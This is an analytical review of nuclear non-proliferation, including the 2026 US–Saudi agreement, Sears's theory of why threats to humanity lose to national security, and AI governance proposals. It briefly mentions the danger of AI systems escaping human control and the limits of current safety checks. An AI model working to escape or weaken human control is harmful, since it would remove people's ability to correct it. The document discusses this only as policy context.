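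*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) addresses the narrower question of whether countries with nuclear power stations are more likely to seek nuclear weapons. The data cover every country in each year from 1954 to 2000. A country counts as having an energy programme if it has a power reactor, and as pursuing weapons if it has taken an important step such as a cabinet-level decision to build them.

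In an average year, 0.17 per cent of countries with an operating power reactor began a weapons programme, compared with 0.25 per cent of those without one. When Miller also counted reactors under construction, the order reversed, to 0.51 per cent for countries with reactors and 0.20 per cent for the rest. These percentages are based on very few cases. The second pair reflects four new weapons programmes among countries with reactors operating or under construction and eleven among the others, over almost half a century. Argentina was the only country with a reactor running when it began to pursue weapons, and scholars dispute whether it wanted them.

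Rich industrial countries find it easier to build both power stations and bombs, so a simple comparison can mislead. Miller ran nine statistical models, most of which allowed for wealth and industry or for political conditions such as rivalries and alliances. Countries with energy programmes were less likely to pursue weapons in seven of the models, but the effect was not clearly different from zero in any of the nine. In the model that counted reactors under construction and allowed for wealth and industry, a programme raised the odds of pursuing weapons by 40 per cent, while industrial capacity multiplied them by seven. Miller accepts that the tests are limited in what they can detect because countries so rarely pursue weapons. The results are evidence against a large effect, but they don't rule out a moderate one.

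Having a nuclear energy programme did not clearly help countries to complete a bomb either. Of the countries that sought weapons, four of the nine with an energy programme succeeded (44 per cent), as did three of the eight without one (38 per cent). This comparison is fragile, because counting North Korea among the countries with a programme would change the rates to 50 and 29 per cent.

Miller attributes this to the attention a civil programme attracts and the dependence it creates. American intelligence agencies underestimated weapons programmes in about 15 per cent of their assessments of countries with power reactors and 52 per cent of their assessments of countries without them. But they were not much more accurate about countries with reactors, because they overestimated those countries' progress far more often. Countries pursuing weapons were under American non-proliferation sanctions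 in 29 per cent of years if they had an energy programme and in 9 per cent if they did not.

Sanctions also hurt more when a country's electricity depends on foreign fuel. When Taiwanese officials met in 1977 to discuss American demands, most said Taiwan had to accept them. They expected nuclear plants to supply half of Taiwan's electricity soon, and the United States controlled the fuel. In the 1940s, Sweden planned to get plutonium for weapons from its civil nuclear programme, but by the 1960s the programme relied on American materials that came with conditions against military use. Miller acknowledges that these are easy cases for the argument, because both governments were friendly to Washington.

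The two studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Fuhrmann counts agreements of every kind, and more than twenty countries signed agreements about nuclear power without starting to build a power reactor. Miller leaves out research reactors, including the Canadian one that supplied the plutonium for India's 1974 explosion. A research reactor provides training and sometimes plutonium without making a country's electricity supply depend on foreign fuel. Nuclear assistance in general may therefore raise the risk of proliferation even if the power stations that sometimes follow do not.

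Suppliers also choose whom to help, and in another study of the same agreements, Fuhrmann found that they do so to strengthen allies, democracies and the enemies of their enemies. A country that shares an enemy with its supplier may well want a bomb because of that enemy, even without civil nuclear help. Statistical controls for security threats can only partly remove this confounding, so the causal effect of civil help is probably smaller than the raw association.

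Miller's more comforting result, that civil programmes restrained weapons development, depended on suppliers, above all the United States, watching their customers and being prepared to cut them off. A policy brief based on the article, published by Harvard's Belfer Center, warns that the decline of the American nuclear industry weakens this restraint. Miller's main data end in 2000, and Russia and China now dominate the export market. If they tolerate more from their customers than the United States did, the next generation of power programmes could have a worse proliferation record than the last.

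### The agreement between the United States and Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia has no power reactor, but it plans to build two large ones and eventually to make its own fuel. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2018 that if Iran developed a nuclear bomb, his country would follow "as soon as possible". For more than a decade, American governments refused to sign a nuclear cooperation agreement with Saudi Arabia unless it gave up enrichment and accepted stronger inspections. In July 2026, the Trump administration signed one without either condition.

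The inspections at issue fall under the Additional Protocol, which supplements a country's standard agreement with the IAEA. Governments negotiated it in the 1990s, after inspectors had missed secret weapons work in Iraq and North Korea. It lets the agency visit places where no nuclear material is present, such as centrifuge workshops, and follow up suspicions about undeclared sites. According to Faulkner, a critic of the Saudi agreement, 144 countries have ratified a version of the protocol.

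Saudi Arabia instead accepted a special arrangement with the United States that lets the IAEA make short-notice inspections at sites where the two countries cooperate. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, spoke of "added layers of very stringent verification". But the text does not appear to give inspectors the right to visit undeclared sites. The arrangement could help catch the diversion of American material, but it would do much less to find a secret plant.

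The two governments will spend two years on a joint study of enrichment. If they then agree in writing, enrichment to 5 per cent could begin in Saudi Arabia, and after a further study the limit could rise to 20 per cent. The United States has never supplied enrichment technology to a country without nuclear weapons. The agreement does not oblige it to start now, and it rules out sharing centrifuge designs. Press reports describe a "black box" plant that Americans would build and run without letting Saudi staff see the machines. They also say that if the study rejects such a plant, Saudi Arabia could pursue enrichment alone or with another supplier after ten years. Two confidential letters may contain the details.

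Supporters have a fair point that requiring Saudi Arabia to renounce enrichment would hold it to a standard few American partners meet. Menton (2026), in *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard*, counts 26 American nuclear cooperation agreements in force, of which only those with Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates meet the "gold standard" of no enrichment, no reprocessing and an Additional Protocol. Dropping the protocol is more unusual. Among America's current partners, only Argentina and Brazil lack one, and they have a regional inspection system. Menton also doubts that the study could justify enrichment soon, because buying fuel is cheaper. The American energy secretary, Chris Wright, said there was "no reason in the near term" for enrichment in a country without a reactor. These views are reassuring about the next few years, but they make the concession harder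 to explain on energy grounds.

Climate change does not appear to have been a priority in the agreement. The Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) lists exports, jobs, energy and national security, non-proliferation standards and a closer partnership with the kingdom, but not climate. President Joe Biden had a diplomatic motive as well. Brookings' *A way forward on a US-Saudi civil nuclear agreement* explains that Saudi Arabia had made nuclear cooperation a condition for normal relations with Israel, which he wanted. The day after announcing the deal, Trump said that it depended on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognised Israel, although the text contains no such condition. Trump was evidently willing to risk the agreement over Saudi relations with Israel, after giving up the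 Additional Protocol to get it.

Non-proliferation ranked much higher in American policy towards Iran than towards Saudi Arabia. De Guzman (2026) notes in *U.S. Reaches Landmark Nuclear Deal With Saudi Arabia* that Washington was still pressing Tehran to surrender its enriched uranium when the Saudi deal was announced. Brad Sherman, a Democratic congressman, objected that a president waging war to prevent proliferation should not assist it for the sake of company profits (quoted in WNYC, *Trump administration signs commercial nuclear deal with Saudi Arabia*). The administration could answer that Iran had hidden facilities, while Saudi Arabia is not known to have broken its obligations. Even so, Washington treated the same technology as an intolerable danger in Iran and as a possible joint venture in Saudi Arabia, Iran's rival.

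The deal is thus poor evidence that climate policy weakens non-proliferation, but fairly good evidence that trade and alliances do. It resembles the 2008 exemption for India, except that Saudi Arabia belongs to the NPT and has no nuclear weapons. The commercial gain is also uncertain, because no American company has sold India a reactor since the exemption. Congress could stop the Saudi agreement only with a veto-proof majority. AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), written in early December, predicts that the agreement will come into force that month, although the Congress elected in November could still obstruct it.

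### Could stricter exports strengthen the regime?

Defenders of nuclear exports argue that a country determined to have reactors will buy them from someone, and that the seller gains influence for decades. Menton agrees that other suppliers would be keen to replace the United States and have usually asked for fewer assurances. The physicist David Albright thinks it might be better for Saudi Arabia to cooperate with Washington than with a partner such as Pakistan, a view that JINSA's *Trump Risks Aiding and Abetting a Nuclear Arms Race* reports and disputes. If he is right, an agreement that gave the United States real control over enrichment might be the least bad outcome.

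This argument is much stronger for reactors than for enrichment. Faulkner points out that Russia and China already cooperate with Saudi Arabia but have not supplied it with enrichment technology. Both belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose guidelines since 2011 have called for an Additional Protocol or a comparable regional arrangement before such a sale. Russia also prefers to sell fuel for the life of a reactor, so it would lose business by helping a customer make its own. If the United States sets the guideline aside, its rivals will have less reason to observe it.

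The United Arab Emirates is the best example of what strict export conditions can achieve. In 2009 it agreed with the United States to forgo enrichment and reprocessing. A South Korean company then built four reactors there, which now supply about a quarter of the country's electricity. Climate policy and non-proliferation did not conflict in this case, because the Emirates got low-carbon power without acquiring a plant that could make bomb material. The two goals do conflict when a country insists on making its own fuel, or when new reactors need fuel enriched to nearly 20 per cent.

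Dependence on imported fuel restrained Taiwan because the United States could stop deliveries, but the same risk gives any importing government a legitimate reason to want its own fuel plant. Since 2019 the IAEA has kept a fuel reserve in Kazakhstan for members whose supply fails for political reasons. It holds enough to run one large reactor for about three years. The reserve reassures customers, but it also reduces some of the suppliers' leverage. The rules are also unequal, because newcomers are asked to give up a technology that older nuclear countries use every day.

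Countries that buy nuclear technology from the United States also compare their terms. Washington forced South Korea to give up a reprocessing plant in the 1970s, but has already opened the way for it to enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel. The United Arab Emirates can ask for new terms under its agreement if the United States gives a neighbour better ones, and the Saudi agreement may now have given it grounds to ask.

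## Why do threats to humanity lose to national security, and does AI follow the pattern?

The United States relaxed its non-proliferation policy towards Pakistan, India and Saudi Arabia because it wanted something from each of them. The political scientist Nathan Sears found that governments also repeatedly fail to act on dangers to the whole human species, because the most powerful states fear one another more than they fear the common danger. He called this macrosecuritisation failure.

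AI was the most recent of his cases. Many of the people who build it have warned that it could cause human extinction, yet much of the US government has treated it as a contest with China. Great powers have sometimes agreed to restrain themselves, but mostly when restraint also served each one's own interests.

### Sears's theory

Sears defended his dissertation at the University of Toronto in October 2022 (Lecavalier 2023), and an online memorial, *Nathan A. Sears (1987–2023)*, reproduces the abstract. No world authority can declare an emergency for humanity and act on it, so the decision falls to the great powers. In a separate paper, Sears proposed counting a state as a great power if it could destroy humanity. He compared eight leading states on nuclear war, climate change and AI, and only China, Russia and the United States qualified.

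These governments can support either of two competing accounts of a danger. In humanity securitisation, the referent object is everyone, the enemy is the danger itself, and the remedy is for states to restrain themselves together. In national securitisation, the referent object is the nation, the enemy is another state, and the remedy is to become stronger than that state. The same technology can fit both accounts. An engineered virus, for example, can be treated as something that no laboratory anywhere should make or as a weapon that an enemy might make first.

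Sears names three conditions that determine whether leaders adopt the humanity account or the national security account of a threat. The first is how stable the distribution of power is, since a government that expects a rival to overtake it has more to fear from restraint. The second is which domestic groups, such as scientists or generals, influence the government and what they want from it. The third is what leaders believe about the threat. Macrosecuritisation fails when these conditions favour the national security account, so that fear of "the Other" outweighs fear of the danger to humanity.

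Sears studied three cases in detail: the attempt to control atomic energy between 1942 and 1946, the negotiation of the Biological Weapons Convention between 1968 and 1972, and AI since 2014. He also compared a longer list of threats more briefly. *Nathan Sears* (Belfield, 2023), a tribute by a Cambridge researcher on existential risk, summarises the results. The great powers came to agree that nuclear proliferation, biological weapons and nuclear winter called for extraordinary action. They reached no such agreement on climate change, biodiversity loss, AI, the prohibition of nuclear weapons or the international control of atomic energy.

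Belfield doubts that biological weapons belong among the successes, because the Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. The question is hard to settle because Sears's definition of failure covers both failing to persuade states and failing to reduce the danger. The convention did well at persuading states but failed badly to restrain the Soviet Union. The case shows that great powers can agree on a threat to humanity while one of them still prepares to cause it.

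The convention also raises a problem for Sears's explanation. President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, before the treaty existed. In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) note that states first dismantled their biological weapons because of national security calculations, and that the United States wanted to keep such weapons from spreading to its adversaries. On this account, national securitisation helped protect humanity. Belfield's other example, the control of anti-ballistic missiles, looks similar. In 1972 the superpowers limited their missile defences because each expected that building more defences would lead the other to build more missiles.

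How much states had to give up may explain much of the record. The NPT let the great powers keep their arsenals, and biological weapons added little to the strength of a country that already had nuclear ones. The ozone hole, which Sears counted as at least a partial success, required industry to replace a group of chemicals for which it was finding substitutes. Nuclear control and climate policy would have required far greater sacrifices. Nuclear winter fits less easily, since the arms cuts of the late 1980s also required substantial sacrifices. This explanation overlaps with Sears's because rivalry makes restraint a greater sacrifice. But if Sears is right, campaigners should change how leaders see the danger, whereas if the size of the sacrifice matters more, they should look for restraints that each government could accept out of self-interest.

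### The failure of atomic control in 1946

In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to approach the Soviet Union about controlling the bomb before anyone used it. They refused, and agreed to have Bohr watched. After Hiroshima, international control gained official support. In January 1946 the UN General Assembly used its first resolution to create an atomic energy commission, whose tasks included proposing how to eliminate atomic weapons.

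The American plan came from a group led by Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who ran a public electricity company. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer supplied many of the ideas. In its March 1946 report, the group rejected a simple ban backed by inspections, because inspectors would always be trying to keep up with national programmes that had legitimate reasons to handle uranium. It proposed that an international authority control the world's uranium and run every plant that could make bomb material, leaving only the safer work to nations. The authority would spread its plants among many countries, so that if one government seized those on its territory, the others would be warned and would still have plants of their own.

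President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan. On 14 June 1946 Baruch told the UN commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead". He also changed the terms so that states that broke the rules would face certain punishment, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the control system was working.

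Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the reverse order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones, then work out controls, and the veto would stay. The order mattered because Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and give up its own programme while the Americans still had bombs, whereas Gromyko's would have required the Americans to destroy their bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building some.

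Both the United States and the Soviet Union continued their nuclear weapons programmes during the talks. On 1 July 1946 the United States exploded an atomic bomb over a fleet of old warships at Bikini. That month Truman wrote to Baruch that the country should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that nobody else could arm. In August he signed a law that stopped the sharing of atomic secrets, even with Britain. Stalin had ordered an all-out programme to build a bomb a year earlier. At the end of December the commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and was never adopted. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

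All three of Sears's conditions favoured treating the bomb as a matter of national security rather than a threat to humanity. The distribution of power was unstable, because the American nuclear monopoly was valuable and everyone knew it would end. The scientists who wanted international control influenced the first draft but had little influence over the final terms, and much of Congress and the military wanted to keep the secret. Truman and Stalin each expected the other to exploit any concession.

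The case is weak evidence because several causes could each have made the plan fail. Stalin would probably have rejected any plan that let foreigners run plants on Soviet soil, whatever Baruch had said about punishment. Sears's theory is consistent with this, because one great power putting itself first is enough for failure, but a theory that fits so many versions of the story gains little support from any of them. Baruch's speech also shows that the order in which a government is willing to give things up is a better guide than its language to which referent object it is defending. He spoke for humanity in the strongest terms while offering a sequence of steps that protected the American lead.

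### Is the obstacle an idea about time?

Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2023), of MGIMO University in Moscow, look for the obstacle in how modern states understand time. They argue in *Is Nuclear Anarchy Sustainable?* that a world of sovereign states assumes that those states will go on competing indefinitely. Medieval Christians expected history to end, and rulers used that expectation to justify universal empires. The modern state developed by rejecting this expectation, and the governments of absolutist France and early modern England banned apocalyptic prophecies. Nuclear weapons bring back the idea that humanity's time could run out.

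They expect this contradiction to have two effects. People who take the end of humanity seriously will try to limit national sovereignty, like the physicists and philosophers who signed the Russell–Einstein Manifesto in 1955. Officials who work within the state system will instead "eternalise" the threat, that is, reinterpret it as compatible with an endless future. Some do this by denying that a nuclear war would be so terrible. Others trust in a technical solution, such as the missile shield that Ronald Reagan proposed in 1983.

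Eternalising hides how a small yearly risk of nuclear war adds up. If the chance of war in any year is *p*, and the years are independent, the chance of at least one war in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A risk of 1 per cent a year comes to about 63 per cent over a century. If the risk started at 1 per cent and then fell by a fifth each year, the total would never pass 5 per cent. Uchaev and Kvartalnov think neither a constant nor a steadily falling risk is realistic, because the danger has risen and fallen in waves. But nuclear war can be avoided indefinitely only if the yearly risk keeps shrinking towards zero, and no nuclear power has a plan for achieving that.

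*Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (Uchaev and Kvartalnov, 2024) applies the argument to atomic control in the 1940s and the climate negotiations of 1987 to 1992, and finds that policy-makers in both cases were inclined to eternalise the danger. Sears's theory does not account for this tendency, which means that leaders may never fully believe in the threat to humanity that they are supposed to weigh against the threat from a rival.

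The evidence for this theory is weaker than the idea itself. The paper quotes phrases from the Acheson–Lilienthal report about protecting "mankind from the evils of atomic warfare", but concedes in a note that these are not the clearest signs of a belief that humanity might end. It also admits in another note that China, ancient Egypt and pre-Christian Rome combined universal empire with an unlimited future. If so, a belief in endless time does not by itself require a world of separate states, and the theory may describe Europe better than China.

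### Is the obstacle an attachment to deterrence?

In *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*, Lewis-Jones (2025) asks why states that rely on nuclear weapons risk a nuclear war in the name of survival when such a war would destroy them. Lewis-Jones cites a recent war game about Taiwan in which three of fifteen rounds ended in a large nuclear exchange between the United States and China, with hundreds of millions of casualties.

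The proposed answer is ontological security, a state's need for a stable sense of what it is, as distinct from its physical safety. Even dangerous routines can supply that stability. A government that has defined itself for decades as a nuclear power facing a particular enemy would lose part of its identity by disarming. One example is NATO's declaration that it will remain a nuclear alliance as long as nuclear weapons exist. Lewis-Jones also sees an opportunity for change, because relying on threats of mass killing conflicts with how liberal states like to see themselves at home.

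Lewis-Jones's *The Competing Securitisation Moves of Nuclear Deterrence and Humanity’s Survival* treats deterrence as a rival securitisation that campaigners for humanity have to overcome before they can establish their own.

A simpler explanation, however, is that a government can recognise that deterrence might fail and still judge that living without it would be more dangerous. That judgement may be wrong, but it is still a judgement about survival. Lewis-Jones moves too quickly from the fact that deterrence endangers the state to the conclusion that survival cannot be the motive.

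Identity does seem to matter in some decisions. In October 1946 Ernest Bevin, Britain's foreign secretary, told colleagues who balked at the expense that Britain needed an atomic bomb with "the bloody Union Jack on top of it", as an official at the meeting recalled. Bevin was complaining about how the American secretary of state had talked to him, so the motive was standing with an ally as much as fear of an enemy. Because Britain had no bomb yet, the episode is better evidence that status can make a country want nuclear weapons than that established routines are hard to give up.

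### What evidence would separate the explanations?

All three explanations predict that governments will usually put the nation first, so another case of this does little to show which explanation is right. They differ on when agreement should be easiest.

| Explanation | Main obstacle | Agreement should be easiest when | Awkward evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sears | Rivalry between great powers | Relations are good and the balance of power is stable | The nuclear powers kept their weapons in the 1990s, when rivalry was low |
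| Uchaev and Kvartalnov | A state system that assumes endless time | The remedy leaves sovereignty intact | Most states accept nuclear inspections without believing that humanity is about to end |
| Lewis-Jones | Attachment to deterrence as part of a state's identity | The weapon is new, or matters little to how the state sees itself | Atomic control failed in 1946, before deterrence was a routine |

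The 1990s are the most informative period because, if rivalry were the whole obstacle, the years after the Cold War should have been the best chance for abolition. Washington and Moscow made deep cuts, which supports Sears, but they never came close to giving up the weapons, which supports Lewis-Jones. Sears could reply that few people were pressing them, because the fear of nuclear war had faded with the rivalry. Private minutes could test these explanations. They would support Sears if ministers accepted the danger to humanity but feared the rival more, and Uchaev and Kvartalnov if ministers assumed that the danger could be managed forever. Lewis-Jones needs cases where officials defended the weapons after they had stopped naming anyone to deter.

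If states' attachment to a technology is the main obstacle to restraining it, governments should find advanced AI easier to restrain than nuclear weapons, because no state has spent eighty years building its identity around AI. But Sears has reason to expect the opposite, because the United States and China are rivals.

### AI as a threat to humanity

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement urging the world to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a priority "alongside" pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers to whole societies. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three leading AI companies, and the prominent researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

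Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classify the statement as a macrosecuritisation that presents AI as an existential threat and calls for action beyond ordinary risk management. The statement clearly presents AI as an existential threat, but it is doubtful that it calls for such action, because the signatories ask for priority without proposing any measure, ordinary or not. It is best described as the start of a securitising move that leaves out the remedy. A macrosecuritisation is also meant to organise other security concerns, whereas the signatories asked for AI risk to rank "alongside" nuclear war and did not ask anyone to care less about nuclear war.

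Scientists from China and Western countries, meeting at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, issued statements in 2023 and 2024 warning of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity" and proposing joint research and international rules. This is close to what Sears would have wanted, since experts from rival powers came together and named a common danger, although they cannot commit their governments.

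The governments have sounded different. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells examined 25 American texts from official bodies, technical experts and the press, and marked passages with thirty codes such as "risk", "adversary" and "regulation". A report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, mentioned China 696 times. About 11 per cent of its coded passages concerned militarisation and 3 per cent regulation. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, 2 per cent concerned militarisation and 20 per cent regulation. Most of the technical texts, by contrast, presented humanity as the thing in danger.

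The study usefully maps these views, but 25 chosen texts cannot show how common each one is, and a national security body was always likely to write about adversaries. The variety within one government is more informative. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells suggest that an institution's mandate, and perhaps the party in power, shapes how it describes AI. This fits Sears's second condition. The outcome depends partly on which office writes the policy, and President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office.

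Warnings about extinction can also strengthen the case for putting national security first. *Theories of AI and the Necessity of Moving Between Disciplines* argues that talk of AI as an existential threat has political and commercial uses, including raising money for new military AI projects. A defence ministry may conclude that it should not let an enemy be the first to get a technology powerful enough to end humanity. Baruch's listeners could draw the same conclusion about the bomb.

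### Aschenbrenner's case for a national effort

The best-known argument for treating AI as a national contest is "Situational Awareness", an essay that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in June 2024. He expected AI systems to automate AI research within a few years and then improve very quickly into superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He concluded that "the United States must win" and that the government would have to take over its development in something like the Manhattan Project.

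His reasons went beyond patriotism. He thought superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, even over countries with nuclear weapons, and he feared what an authoritarian government would do with it. He also thought a longer lead would make development safer. If the United States led by only a month or two, it could not risk slowing down at the most dangerous moment. With a lead of a year or two, it could spend an extra six months making sure the systems did what people intended. He worried most that China or another adversary would steal a nearly finished system, which would wipe out the lead. He believed governments, unlike companies, could protect their secrets from a determined state.

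Aschenbrenner's essay mentions national security 31 times and humanity six times. It presents China as the main enemy and uncontrolled AI as the second. According to Sears's theory, framing the threat this way leads to failure. Critics who apply the theory to the essay raise three objections that deserve an answer.

They doubt that a government would use its lead to proceed more cautiously. The Manhattan Project continued after the Allies learned that Germany was not close to building a bomb, and in the late 1950s American politicians demanded more missiles to close a gap with the Soviet Union that did not exist. Officials told that the nation's survival depends on winning are unlikely to believe they are safely ahead.

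The critics also argue that if superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent, China would have a strong motive to attack before the United States finished building it. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells likewise mention the danger of strikes on data centres. Aschenbrenner's programme could therefore endanger the nuclear restraint that campaigners and diplomats have spent decades building, even if nobody intended to use a nuclear weapon.

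The critics' last objection is that Aschenbrenner's essay helps to create the race it describes. He dismissed a pause in a few words, although by his own estimates superintelligence would be so expensive that funding it might require a national emergency. The critics argue that without that emergency there would be more time. They add that an agreement might be easier to reach than in 1946, because neither side would have to give up a weapon it already had.

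Some people who work on AI safety still side with Aschenbrenner. They accept that he overstated his case by calling the national approach inevitable, but point out that this does not make cooperation with China likely. AI may also differ too much from earlier technologies for a handful of historical cases to settle the matter. A more practical argument is that if American politicians will not listen to warnings about threats to humanity, security officials may be the only allies with enough influence to impose any safeguards. Others find the criticism of Aschenbrenner circular, because Sears's definition of macrosecuritisation failure already includes the failure to deal with the danger.

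The charge of circularity is fair against the definition, but it does not weaken the critics' best objection, the historical one about leads. Aschenbrenner's safety argument works only if the government that wins the race then chooses to slow down, and he gave little reason to expect that it would. His confidence that researchers could make superintelligence safe within months also resembles the technical optimism that Uchaev and Kvartalnov find in Reagan's missile shield. Such optimism allows a government to keep competing while assuming that the danger will be dealt with later. Cooperation has a different weakness, which is that forbidden systems are much harder to define for AI than they were for nuclear weapons. In 1946 an inspector could look for mines and factories, whereas AI improves in small steps for commercial reasons, with no clear point at which a system becomes forbidden.

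The framing of AI as a national security issue has official support. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can).

### Whom do current proposals protect?

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that nations must urgently agree on the core principle that humans must always keep control of AI systems. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) presents this as a call to all countries. Burnham wants the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to adopt a "Manchester Compact". The compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes'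 *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026).

The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports a warning from Britain's AI Security Institute that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems. Burnham also said there was evidence that AI had helped in a cyberattack on Britain's work and pensions ministry the week before. His referent object is humanity, and the attack on Britain makes the danger concrete. Yet although he describes a threat that could escape human control, the checks and incident reports he proposes are ordinary regulation of the kind governments ask of airlines.

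Proposals to limit development are more demanding. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, another American non-profit, published a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports it. The call lists human extinction among its concerns, along with lost freedoms, economic displacement and national security. This range helps to recruit signatories with different fears, but it also means that a government could share every concern on the list and still decide that national security requires building superintelligence first.

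American export controls on computer chips have the clearest national security purpose. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the advanced chips used to train AI, saying they could help China build better weapons, speed up military decisions and abuse human rights. A month earlier Jake Sullivan, the president's national security adviser, had said the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies. Washington has since loosened and tightened the controls several times, and in 2025 it agreed to allow some sales in return for a share of the revenue. A government that believed the nation's survival was at stake would hardly have sold exemptions, so even national security concerns have had to compete with trade.

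| Proposal | Who is to be protected | What is the threat | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction statement, 2023 | Humanity | AI | None named |
| "Situational Awareness", 2024 | The United States and the "free world" | Mainly China | A government programme to build superintelligence first |
| Call to prohibit superintelligence, 2025 | Humanity, with individuals and nations | Superintelligence | A ban until conditions are met |
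| Manchester Compact, 2026 | Humanity | Loss of human control | Human intervention, reporting and independent checks |
| US chip controls, from 2022 | The United States | China's military use of AI | Export licences |

Only the chip controls, which came from speakers for the nation, are binding law with penalties. Speakers for humanity have produced statements and proposals. On this evidence, AI has so far followed Sears's pattern. The G20 will be a better test than any of the statements because it works by consensus and its members include China, Russia and the United States.

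Measures taken for national security can still protect other countries. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give the example of a government that makes AI companies guard their models against Chinese theft, which would also keep the models from terrorists. A state that stops its own companies' systems from helping to design biological weapons likewise protects other countries. They conclude that the effects depend less on the referent object than on how governments define the threat and what they do about it. Washington and Beijing might both accept limits that neither would accept for humanity's sake if each came to fear losing control of AI as a threat to itself, but they will not if each mainly fears the other's success.

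This qualifies Sears's theory at the same point as the Biological Weapons Convention did. It also bears on the comparison with Lewis-Jones, because governments have struggled to restrain AI even though it is new. This suggests that rivalry can block agreement without a long attachment to a weapon. Attachment may still develop, though. A 2019 executive order by President Trump was titled *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, and a country that sees itself as the leader may come to find second place intolerable for reasons that have little to do with safety.

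### The case for managing AI as a risk

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells would rather avoid the contest between the two kinds of securitisation. They draw on research that separates threats from risks. A threat is a direct danger to survival, usually posed by an enemy, and it justifies secrecy and exceptional powers. A risk is a condition that could lead to harm, and it justifies precautions such as safety margins, monitoring and regular review. Biden's order mostly treated AI as a risk. It required the developers of the largest models to report on their training and test results, much as drug and aircraft manufacturers must report to regulators.

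Rules of this kind can last for decades, whereas an emergency has to end or lose its audience. These rules do not need an enemy, so rival states can adopt similar ones without much trust in each other. They also give governments less excuse to seize power. To show how far emergency thinking could go, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells cite a proposal in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers mass surveillance as a way to stop anyone from developing a sufficiently destructive technology. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, similarly question whether policies made in humanity's name protect people or spread the power of those who make them.

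Risk management also makes sense because experts disagree widely about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe and how it might do so. A regulator can require tests for several dangers and change the tests as evidence comes in, whereas an official who declares an emergency has to pick one danger and one remedy, and may pick wrongly.

The approach is weakest against the most serious dangers. Precautions depend on mistakes being small enough to learn from, which would not be true if a system escaped human control for good. A safety check is also of little use if nobody knows how to make one that works on the next generation of models, which is why the AI Security Institute's warning is important. Ordinary rules are also easy to undo, as happened with Biden's order. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells accept that some measures probably do require securitisation, including a regime in which governments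 or an international agency register, monitor and control every AI system above a certain capability.

The approach can therefore depend on the measure. Reporting, testing and incident disclosure do not require anyone to declare that humanity's survival is at stake, and such a declaration might make them harder to agree on by bringing in the military and secrecy. An enforceable limit on the most powerful systems is different because it would require the United States and China to give up an advantage that each believes the other wants, with inspectors to check that neither was cheating. The last attempt to put a new technology under that kind of control failed within a year.

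## Does attention to one global threat reduce attention to another?

The 2023 statement on AI extinction risk is worded as though a new global priority could be added without displacing another. Others doubted this, and a *Nature* editorial that year urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI already poses risks. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies by asking why people should not care about both present and future risks.

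The answer depends on which resource is considered. Public worry, space on media and political agendas, and campaigners' effort and money are all limited, but some can expand more easily than others. In the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, people in several countries posted and read much less about climate change, yet surveys found them nearly as worried about it as before, and sometimes more worried.

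### Public worry

The psychologist Elke Weber proposed that people have limited emotional resources, a "finite pool of worry", so someone who becomes more worried about one danger will worry less about another, and immediate dangers tend to displace distant ones. *Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025), a review of the research, cites some early evidence that fits this idea. In a study of Argentine farmers, political worries were lower when climate worries were higher. In studies from Britain and the United States, concern about climate change fell during the recession that began in 2008. But a recession also gives people a motive to doubt a problem that is expensive to solve, so the recession studies cannot show that a limited capacity for worry caused the decline.

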